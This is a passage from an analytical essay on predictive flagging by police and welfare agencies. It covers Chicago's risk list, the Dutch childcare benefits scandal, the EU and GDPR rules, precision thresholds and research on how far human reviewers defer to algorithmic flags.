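The list did not make people on it any safer. Commanders had little guidance on how to use it, and most told officers to make contact with the people named. After adjusting for other differences, Saunders and colleagues found that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people off it, based on nine arrests against five in the matched group. The police suggested this was because officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the list helped produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it, even though the model had predicted who would be killed, not who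 would shoot.

Later versions of the Chicago police's risk model used arrests as inputs, so an arrest prompted by a score could raise the person's next score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the models counted arrests even if a court had acquitted the person. The force scored everyone arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018 it had scores for 399,412 people, but it had not updated them since August 2016. Officers had been mentioning the scores in arrest reports since 2015, and one intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, although only about 16% were. The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

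Better models have not removed the base-rate problem. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) describes a model trained on almost 644,000 people in Chicago police records. The model predicts who will be shot rather than who will be arrested, so its labels depend less on police suspicion. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 150, compared with 27 in the welfare example, yet about 435 of the 500 were not shot. A high risk of being shot could be a good reason to offer someone help, but it is not evidence that the person will shoot anybody.

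American authorities still use software to flag people who are not suspected of a specific crime. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing names to local police, who pulled them over. If an agency running such a system recorded only the stops that uncovered wrongdoing, the system would look accurate no matter how many innocent drivers it flagged.

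### The European ban and British plans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. *Profiling* means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

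Because of the word "solely", a police force could argue that an officer's review or some additional fact takes its system outside the ban. Forecasts about places are generally not covered either, as long as they don't score individuals. A model that predicts only who will be shot would also not be covered. And because the law covers only AI, a points score that officials wrote by hand might fall outside the ban even if it flagged the same people.

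The Act does not bind British police at home. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted map, to be working by 2030, that would forecast where crime was likely in England and Wales. Earlier that year, Statewatch had revealed a Ministry of Justice project on predicting who might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research.

### Breaking the loop

A police force can weaken the loop by recording how it learned of each offence. In the example of North and South, if the force sets aside the 20 offences that the patrol discovered, each district has 40, and the apparent difference stops growing. The force can still use the discoveries if it weights them by patrol time. Plainfield's crime reports did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the incident, so nobody could have used them to make this correction. A welfare office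 likewise needs to record which cases of fraud it found because of a flag.

The force should also assign some patrols at random. Suppose the patrol in the example works 300 shifts a year and the force assigns 30 of them this way, 15 to each district. If officers found offences at the same rate as before, they would find about 12 in each district on those shifts. That is too few to measure a small difference between the districts, but enough to show that South is not a quiet district.

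To test the forecasts' accuracy, the force has to compare flagged areas with unflagged ones and leave some flagged areas without extra patrols. When officers patrolled the software's boxes in Southwest Los Angeles, the share of crimes inside them fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. The patrols may have prevented some crimes, but a drop from 46 crimes to 38 could easily be chance. If the force chooses at random which flagged boxes to patrol, it can measure both the accuracy of the forecast and the effect of the patrols.

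Random assignment also works for a list of people if the flag leads to an offer of help. When a support programme has fewer places than there are high-risk people, a lottery is a fair way to choose among them, and those not chosen provide a comparison group. Chicago's police were unwilling to randomise, so RAND had to compare people on the list with people who had similar records but had been left off it.

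## Deciding what a flag may set in motion

Chicago's police gave their commanders a list of people at risk and little guidance on what to do about them. An agency should decide how staff may respond to a flag before it starts flagging people, because a flag can justify one response and not another. If a system's flags are right one time in three, a flag is enough reason to ask somebody for a payslip but not to stop their income.

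### How reliable a flag has to be

Let *p* be the system's precision, *H* the harm of acting against an innocent person, and *B* the benefit of acting against a guilty one. Acting on a flag then brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The benefit is larger only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the harm is 20 times the benefit, precision has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%.

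| Harm to an innocent person, compared with the benefit | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person does ten times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, then punishment requires a precision of about 91%. The system in the opening example has a precision of 8%, so its flags can justify only responses whose harm to an innocent person is less than a tenth of their benefit when the person is guilty.

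Agencies easily overestimate *B* because they forget what a milder response would have achieved. Suppose a welfare office can stop a monthly payment of €1,000 at once, or ask for documents and decide a month later. If the claimant is a fraudster, stopping at once saves one extra payment, or €1,000. If the claimant is honest, the family may miss its rent and have to borrow, at a cost of perhaps €3,000. The office should stop the payment at once only if more than 75% of such flags are right. If it wrongly counted a whole year's payments as the benefit, it would set that threshold at 20%.

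Average precision can also mislead. Suppose 100 flags with high scores are right 90% of the time and 100 with lower scores are right 50%. Together they have a precision of 70%, but an agency that requires 65% precision to act may act only on the high-scoring flags. The agency also needs enough evidence for the figure it relies on. To show that precision is at least 95%, by the rule of three, it would have to investigate about 60 randomly chosen flags and find no errors.

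### Rights are not only costs

This calculation weighs one person's loss against other people's gain, so a large enough gain can justify almost any loss. If an authority valued catching a terrorist at 1,000 times the harm of detaining an innocent person for a week, the calculation would justify detaining 999 innocent people for a week to catch one terrorist. Rights to liberty and a fair hearing are supposed to prevent such exchanges.

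High precision does not prove that an individual did anything wrong either. In a variant of an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 100 people watch a rodeo and only five of them have paid. Any spectator is 95% likely to have sneaked in, but fining all 100 on that basis would be unjust, because the percentage describes the crowd and nobody has checked what any one spectator did. Equal treatment is another limit, since a characteristic such as nationality might improve a system's predictions and still be an unlawful reason to single people out.

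Whoever estimates *H* may also set it too low, because recovered money appears in the agency's accounts and the harm a wrong accusation does to a family does not. An agency can use the calculation to reject a response as too harsh, but a response that passes may still violate someone's rights.

### A benefit that parents could lose entirely

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when an agency counts its gains and neglects the harm. Parents in the Netherlands can get back up to 96% of their childcare costs if their income is low, and a third if it is high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits office pays this money in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards.

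For years the office applied an "all-or-nothing" rule. If parents had not paid their full share of the costs, or a signature was missing, it demanded the whole year's benefit back. Most families had already spent the money on childcare.

Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it. The parents owe the remaining €1,000 but pay only €700. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they must repay the full €9,000 benefit. If the office instead reimburses 90% of the €9,700 that reached the childcare provider, they repay €270.

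The law did not clearly require the harsher method. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a 2020 report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, traces the method to a choice by the benefits office. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised assessing each case individually and saw room for proportionate awards, but said the strict approach could be argued in court. The office chose the strict approach and defended it before the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which let it stand. The office treated the judgments as a reason to continue. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate repayment that December.

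The rule also distorts any measure of accuracy. If a flag counts as correct whenever the application contained an error, the flag on this family was correct, and a system could reach 95% precision and still ruin people over €270. When an agency calculates precision, it has to count a flag as correct only if the case is serious enough to justify the planned response.

### The risk classification model

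In April 2013 Dutch television reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect benefits. The gang had claimed housing and healthcare benefits, not childcare benefit, but the broadcast led to pressure for tougher checks on all three. The consultancy Deloitte had just proposed a model for scoring applications, and the benefits office had agreed to a pilot. Four days after the broadcast, officials decided to speed it up. They developed, tested and introduced the model over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry.

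*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the most detailed account of how the model worked. The benefits office trained the model on past correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen risk factors, and the system added up the points for each application. An employee said that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials for checking. The benefits office described a slightly different method, in which officials checked essentially all applications that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring of those below. The officials could not see which factors had raised a score.

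One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough to produce a high score by itself. Foreigners who live in the country lawfully may receive the benefit, but the model had no factor for lawful residence, so it did not use citizenship to test whether they were entitled to it. The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The office dropped the factor in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

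The 2024 inquiry found that the office had never tested whether the risk factors were valid. The model also used postcode area and single parenthood, and it repeatedly selected people of non-Dutch origin, people on low incomes and single mothers. Training the model on records of past corrections could not replace that test, because those records had the selective labels problem.

Accounts differ on whether an official looked at a flagged case before the parents suffered any consequences. Amnesty International writes that the "immediate effect" of selection was a suspension of payments, which suggests that nobody looked first. But it cites the data protection authority, whose finding was weaker. The authority found that selection led to a manual check, which could delay the payment, and that officials often asked for documents. If they approved the application, the office paid the benefit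 with any arrears. The authority questioned staff and inspected the systems itself, so its version is more reliable. A delay can still seriously harm a family that has to pay for childcare every month.

### Investigating parents as a group

Many of the best-known victims were caught up in a separate, manual operation. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team (CAF, by its Dutch initials) to find intermediaries who organised fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* (2020), a review of the team's work by the government's internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk, found that all 149 cases concerning benefits had started with a specific tip about an intermediary.

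In the CAF 11 case, the team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials consulted fraud investigators and prosecutors and concluded that there was no fraud at the agency. The benefits office still pursued the parents who used the agency, as a group. An official advisory committee counted 302 parents, and the auditors later put the number at 309 because seven more had come to light.

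The office stopped payments to 163 of the 309 before checking them individually. In the other 148 cases it did the same to 1,151 of 9,402 people. The auditors treat these figures as approximate because the records were incomplete and partly wrong. Parents then had to prove their entitlement, much as Robodebt's recipients had to disprove a debt. The office generally demanded every invoice and proof of payment for two years, and until late 2015 it often did not tell parents which papers were missing. Of the 247 parents in CAF 11 who objected, 232 waited longer than the legal limit of 84 days for a decision.

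In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office could suspend a benefit on suspicion of misuse but not end it. The tax authority says that in July 2016 it had already given up stopping payments before checking cases individually.

### An invented base rate of 80%

Senior tax officials knew that innocent parents could be caught up in these group investigations. In 2015 they noted that they should talk to politicians about the "dilemma" of an approach in which 80% of the group were supposedly in the wrong and 20% were not. The Tweede Kamer's 2020 committee found that this ratio was an assumption with no quantitative basis.

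Even if the guess of 80% precision had been correct, it would not have justified stopping the payments. In a group of 309 parents, about 62 innocent ones would have lost their payments. At that precision, acting is worthwhile only if the harm to an innocent family is less than four times the benefit of acting against a guilty one. The office could have asked for documents while it kept paying. It could also have tested the guess by fully investigating 50 parents chosen at random, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

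Later figures from CAF 11 show that, after checking individual cases, the office stopped at least one benefit for 280 of the 309 parents, or 91%. The auditors concluded that most of these parents had no right to the benefit under the rules as the courts then interpreted them. Those rules included the all-or-nothing rule, so the 91% can include parents who made small errors and is not an estimate of fraud.

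Many of those decisions were also overturned. Of the parents who objected, 49% won at least one objection. That is about 121 people, or 39% of the whole group, already almost twice the 20% officials had assumed were in the right. In about 60% of the objections the auditors examined, the parents had sent documents they had not supplied when first asked. This partly excuses the original decisions, but it also shows that a missing document was poor evidence against a parent.

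Officials also searched by nationality. An alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, according to Amnesty International. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry describes a database query, so officials may not have contacted every family. Even if all 150 in the alert had committed fraud, they would make up only 2.5% of the group. The other 5,900 or so came under suspicion only because they shared the suspects' nationality.

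### From a debt to an accusation of intent

Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a payment plan based on their income. After they had been on the plan for two years, the tax authority would stop actively collecting the rest. But it refused the plan if it thought the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence". Parents with that label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which would be €375 a month for the family in the example. If they fell behind, the authority could seize a car or force the sale of a home. Debt counselling services could also turn them away.

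The authority gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. When the government later reviewed a sample, it found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, so it does not show that 94% of the parents were innocent. But a frequent reason for the label was that parents had been late to report that their childcare had ended, which does not prove fraud.

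The 2020 parliamentary committee's report confirms that the office used some financial threshold for the intent label, but not that it applied the label automatically. The committee cites a February 2016 memo that proposed giving the label, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. When the committee reported, it was still unknown whether the office had adopted the proposal. Amnesty International nevertheless reports as fact that the authority automatically presumed intent if a parent owed more than €3,000.

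The size of a debt is poor evidence of intent. Parents with low incomes received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest repayment demands. In the example, an error worth €270 produces a debt of €9,000, which is three times the proposed threshold.

Suspicion also spread to other parts of the tax authority. From November 2013 to February 2020, the authority kept a register of possible fraud that about 4,500 employees could consult. It contained unchecked tips, confirmed fraudsters and people who had been investigated without any evidence being found against them. Officials nevertheless stopped or refused benefits because of entries in it. An agency needs to set an expiry date for the flags it keeps and delete those it has found to be wrong, including copies it has sent elsewhere.

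### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model influenced whom officials checked, but the repayment rule determined how much a family owed for an error. If the office had used the same model with proportionate repayment, the family in the example might have waited for its money and then repaid €270. If the office had chosen families by lottery and kept the all-or-nothing rule, a family with the same error would still have owed €9,000.

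The model probably selected only a minority of the victims directly. If officials checked 100 applications a month from May 2013 to the end of 2019, they checked about 8,000 in total and must have approved some of them. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The estimate is rough, because the office may have checked more than 100 applications in some months, and staff sometimes looked up risk scores during group investigations. Even Amnesty International, which concentrates on the model, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

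The office had a financial reason to be strict. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by reducing mistaken payments. Its managers worked towards this target until 2019. The target measured the money saved but not the harm to parents who should have been paid.

The 2020 committee blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, although the Council of State had advised including one. The committee's terms of reference excluded risk profiles, so the model's small role in its findings doesn't show that the model did little harm. The 2024 inquiry did examine the model, and also found failures by all three branches of the state.

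The law and the way officials applied it therefore probably caused most of the financial harm. The model's main harm was discrimination, because it exposed foreign parents to extra checks under rules that severely punished small errors. That was a serious wrong even when a check found nothing and the family eventually got its money.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It had promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, and by June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. Those payments came to at least €570 million, nearly 23 times the annual savings target. Complicated procedures and disputes between authorities slowed the rest, and Amnesty International warned that some parents would wait years.

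### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, such as scoring, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has such an effect. The law allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national or EU law, provided there are safeguards.

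In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign off every score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

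The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Dutch officials who checked flagged applications could not see the reasons for a score either.

The ruling concerned a private contract, but its reasoning could well apply to a benefits office. If payment stops as soon as a system flags an application, and an official reviews it only later, the score has in effect determined the suspension. If officials review first but approve nearly every flag, the office may also be drawing strongly on the score. The court did not say what share of flags officials may follow before their office counts as drawing strongly on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan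 in almost all cases.

When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened its investigation in 2019, one of its questions was whether the Dutch model broke Article 22, but the three violations it found all concerned nationality. Article 22 would not have solved the whole problem, because it sets no minimum precision and a person who applies an all-or-nothing rule can do as much damage as a computer. It also does not cover police work on criminal offences, where a separate EU directive sets a similar restriction.

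### Matching the response to the evidence

An agency can turn these limits into a list of permitted responses. The harsher responses need *corroboration*, which is evidence that supports a flag but does not derive from it, such as an employer's payslip. A second official who reads the same score does not provide corroboration. The precision figures below are illustrative and based on rough guesses about harm and benefit, and each agency has to make its own guesses.

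| Response | Illustrative precision | What the agency needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Look at records it already holds | 1% | A flag from a tested rule or model |
| Ask a neutral question | 10% | A specific discrepancy that it can explain to the person |
| Demand many documents or visit the home | 50% | A reason in the file besides the score, and an official's decision |
| Delay or suspend a payment | 75% | Corroboration, a chance for the person to reply, a check for hardship and a time limit |
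| Stop a benefit or demand money back | 95% | Proof of the amount for each period, and a decision the person can appeal |
| Impose a penalty or record fraud | 99% | Separate proof of intent, confirmed by a second official |

A neutral question states the discrepancy and asks for an explanation: "Your childcare centre reported 40 hours in March and you reported 60. Can you tell us which is right?" It doesn't mention fraud, and it comes with a telephone number and time to reply. If the person doesn't reply, the agency can ask the childcare centre.

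Even when a system meets the figure in the table, the agency still needs the evidence in the last column. If 96% of a system's flags are right, the agency still has to establish what each person owes, or it will send false demands to the 4% who were wrongly flagged. Each harsher step also requires new evidence about that person, so the agency can't justify one by counting the same flag again.

The best argument for acting early is that late checks also hurt people. Before 2011 the Dutch benefits office checked applications only after it had paid, sometimes five years later, and honest parents could discover a large debt long after they had spent the money. Delaying a first payment for a few days to make a phone call can be kinder than that. It can also be the only way to stop a gang that would otherwise empty its bank accounts by the following week. If one account number appears on 40 unrelated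 applications, that corroborates the flag, and a short suspension is reasonable. If only some of a family's childcare hours are disputed, the office can keep paying for the rest.

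## How far reviewers defer to flags

An agency that requires an official's decision before it stops a payment or arrests someone relies on that official to notice when a flag is wrong. How often people notice varies widely. In flight simulators, people have followed a machine's instructions even when their own gauges contradicted them. But child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania rejected a third of the flags their employer had labelled mandatory.

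Deference is the extra agreement that the flag itself causes. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove deference, because an official who confirms 95% of flags may be trusting them blindly or may have checked them carefully and found 95% of them right. To measure deference, researchers compare decisions on similar cases with and without a flag, or look at cases in which they know the flag was wrong.

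### People who ignored their own gauges

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid followed about four of its six wrong instructions, although they knew their gauges were always accurate. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a paper on such an experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the results as cause for alarm about modern cockpits.

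On average, the students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid is unlikely to explain their errors. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for part of the task.

Attention is probably a better explanation. The students had to follow a moving circle with a joystick throughout each flight, and every look at the gauges distracted them from it. The 2010 review of complacency and bias also gives attention a central role, reporting that people monitor automation poorly when their other tasks compete with it. Trust matters too, because after a long run of correct prompts, checking the next one seems a waste of effort, and usually is.

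In a follow-up, 144 students followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and working in pairs made no difference. Professional pilots have made similar errors in simulators, and some later "remembered" signals that they had expected but that had never appeared. An official who sincerely reports checking a file may be mistaken in the same way.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries, who were also young and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

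In the easier rounds with an algorithm, the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures understate deference to wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was right, which were about half the total. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

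Even these rates include trials in which a participant's first answer already matched the bad advice. In practice rounds, the public were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If they did as well in the experiment, the public abandoned a correct answer about 35% of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the cadets about 11%.

Both groups in the experiment also "rejected" right advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence of algorithm aversion because the count includes everyone who kept their first answer. The public's percentage covers 1,592 trials, about the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm, so it must include people whose first answer was right and whom the algorithm merely confirmed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

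The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they were also better at recognising aircraft and took the test three years later than the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public reacted almost equally to both.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

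Allegheny County in Pennsylvania provides evidence from people doing their real job, where mistakes can hurt someone, unlike those of students in a simulator. Its call workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

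For a time, a software fault produced wrong scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
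|---|---|
| Correct score high enough for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score high enough for the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Label shown on the screen | 66% |
| Label shown only because of the fault | 57% |

The tool clearly influenced the workers: the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose by 13 percentage points once it was in use. But they still declined to investigate 34% of all the reports with a mandatory label, and 43% of those with the label only because of the fault. They investigated the other 57% of these wrongly labeled reports. Nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated anyway, because the researchers could not reproduce the fault on reports from before the tool.

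The workers were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a score was too high, they hardly reacted except at the top of the scale. Innocent families would benefit more from the reverse pattern. One possible reason for the difference is that false zeros mostly hide past problems, so there may have been fewer large overestimates to notice.

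The workers were well placed to catch errors because they had heard the call, could see the correct history in the county's records, and had done the job without a score. Some of their evidence therefore did not depend on the faulty calculation. The comparison counts a score as wrong only if it was miscalculated, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of investigations ending without any services for the family fell from 63% to 56% after the tool arrived.

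### Judges and admissions officers

American courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants will miss a court date or commit another offence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews what happens when judges see these scores and finds modest effects at most.

Two laboratory experiments used members of the public instead of judges. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, people who saw a pretrial risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. In the other, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

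The strongest evidence comes from a field trial that randomized whether the judge saw a score in each of 1,891 cases. Judges who saw one followed its recommendation 70% of the time, a seemingly high rate of deference, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't. In Virginia, where courts use scores in sentencing, judges relied on them less over time, although critics often fear that reliance will grow.

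Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. That is fair for judges on average, but a small average effect could hide some judges who follow wrong scores and others who reject right ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. An agency that knows only its overall override rate can't tell these two kinds of reviewer apart.

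In a larger trial, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally defensible models to score 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and chance determined which score the admissions officers saw. About 4.4% of applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score, compared with about 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be luck.

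This is good evidence against strong deference, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. The margin of error extends to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The officers also had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that the models had not used, and they didn't have to act on the scores.

### Whom reviewers choose to believe the system about

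Reviewers may also trust a system's predictions more for some people than for others. In experiments on judging teachers, participants showed no general tendency to follow a prediction that contradicted other evidence. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern researchers call *selective adherence*. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

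After Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them to set harsher terms more often for black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to research that Lee and colleagues describe. In Virginia, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to be more lenient towards young defendants, but gave black defendants longer sentences.

Human discretion can also reduce a disparity. Another study found that in Allegheny County, the gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9% when workers made the decisions. It would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone.

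An audit of the model can't detect selective adherence, because it arises when reviewers decide whether to follow a flag. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers override 50% of those flags in one group and 30% in the other. Then 50 innocent people in the first group and 70 in the second are investigated, even though the model made the same number of errors in each. An agency has to compare its reviewers' decisions across groups as well as its model's flags.

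### When wrong flags are rare

People who search for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Someone checking X-rays of luggage tends to miss a larger share of the knives if one bag in 500 contains a knife than if every second bag does. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. When people expect to find nothing, they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before deciding that they have found something.

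When a system's precision is 8%, few of the people it flags are offenders, so a reviewer gets used to dismissing flags and may dismiss right ones too. At 99%, wrong flags are rare. A reviewer who handles 20 flags a day, or 100 in a five-day week, would see about one wrong flag a week, and checking the other 99 would change nothing.

Even a rational reviewer would need stronger evidence to reject a flag from a more precise system. Suppose the reviewer notices a discrepancy in the file that appears in 40% of wrong flags and 2% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the discrepancy makes the odds that the flag is wrong 20 times higher.

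| Precision of the system | Chance that a flag is wrong before the official reads the file | Chance after the official notices the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 99% | 1% | 17% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 9% |

If 90% of flags are correct, the official should conclude from the discrepancy that this flag is probably wrong, but if 99% are correct, it is still probably right. At 99%, an official who can only confirm or reject the flag would reasonably confirm it, and would be acting against an innocent person about one time in six. That risk is high enough to justify a phone call, so the official needs the option of asking for more evidence.

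Experiments on automation bias support this worry to some extent. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy itself makes automation bias more likely. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the aids differed in consistency as well as accuracy. People may stay more alert with a varying aid because they notice its occasional failures.

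A less precise system would not be better, because reviewers would have far more wrong flags to catch. But if reviewers catch only two in ten of the wrong flags from a system with 99% precision, there is an 80% chance that they will confirm a flag on an innocent person. Good overall results therefore don't mean that the agency can count on review to protect that person.

### Why the studies disagree

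The results may conflict because many experiments tested people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Two others tested people with relevant expertise, but on tasks unrelated to their jobs. When experts did realistic work, researchers found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

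With so few studies, this is only a plausible pattern, and experts sometimes defer too. Pilots, for example, made automation errors in simulators of their own cockpits. Mental fatigue can lead reviewers to look only at what the software highlighted. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when a case is complex or the evidence conflicts, and those are often the cases where an agency most needs an independent check.

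Researchers disagree about which types of task produce automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate it with questions that have a knowable answer, such as whether an engine is failing, and associate algorithm aversion with forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. But most of the studies in which Ziadeh and Knoche found automation bias involved forecasts, so a benefits office can't assume that its staff will be sceptical of its software just because it makes forecasts.

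People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still does better than they do. Those who haven't seen it fail may prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. An agency's staff may therefore trust a new system too much at first, then too little after a few embarrassing errors.

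Officials may also follow a flag they don't believe. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe a concern that officials will rely too much on an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from its advice. Suppose an official would get into 20 times as much trouble for clearing a real fraudster as for sending an innocent person to investigation. By the formula for when to act on a flag, the official is better off confirming any flag with more than about a 5% chance of being right. At a precision of 8%, that could be nearly every flag, even though the official knows most are wrong. Teaching this official about automation bias wouldn't change these decisions, because the official has already judged the evidence correctly.

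Workload can make reviewers either more or less likely to defer to flags. Allegheny County investigates about as many reports as its staff can handle, and the share investigated stayed at around 45% after the tool arrived. Workers there had a reason to reject wrong flags, because each one they accepted used up time that another child might have needed. An office that sends out letters automatically has no such limit. If confirming a flag there takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, a busy official will tend to confirm.

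Reviewers can defer to flags in almost any setting, but they don't do so at a fixed rate. How much they defer depends heavily on whether they have evidence of their own, enough time to use it, and nothing to lose by disagreeing.

### Police and benefits offices

Benefits officials probably defer to flags more than the results for judges suggest. A judge decides in public, often after hearing a defence lawyer argue against detention, and doesn't answer to whoever supplied the score. A benefits official usually works through a queue of files and may hear from the claimant only after the decision. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims could not see why an application had a high score.

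The Allegheny findings apply better to a benefits office, provided its staff can open the original records and contact people. They would not apply to an office where the reviewer sees only the data the model used, because even a careful reviewer would repeat any mistake in those data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny workers saw only a score. If the software had also displayed the data behind it, the workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. A case summary written by a language model could create the same problem, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice a payslip it leaves out.

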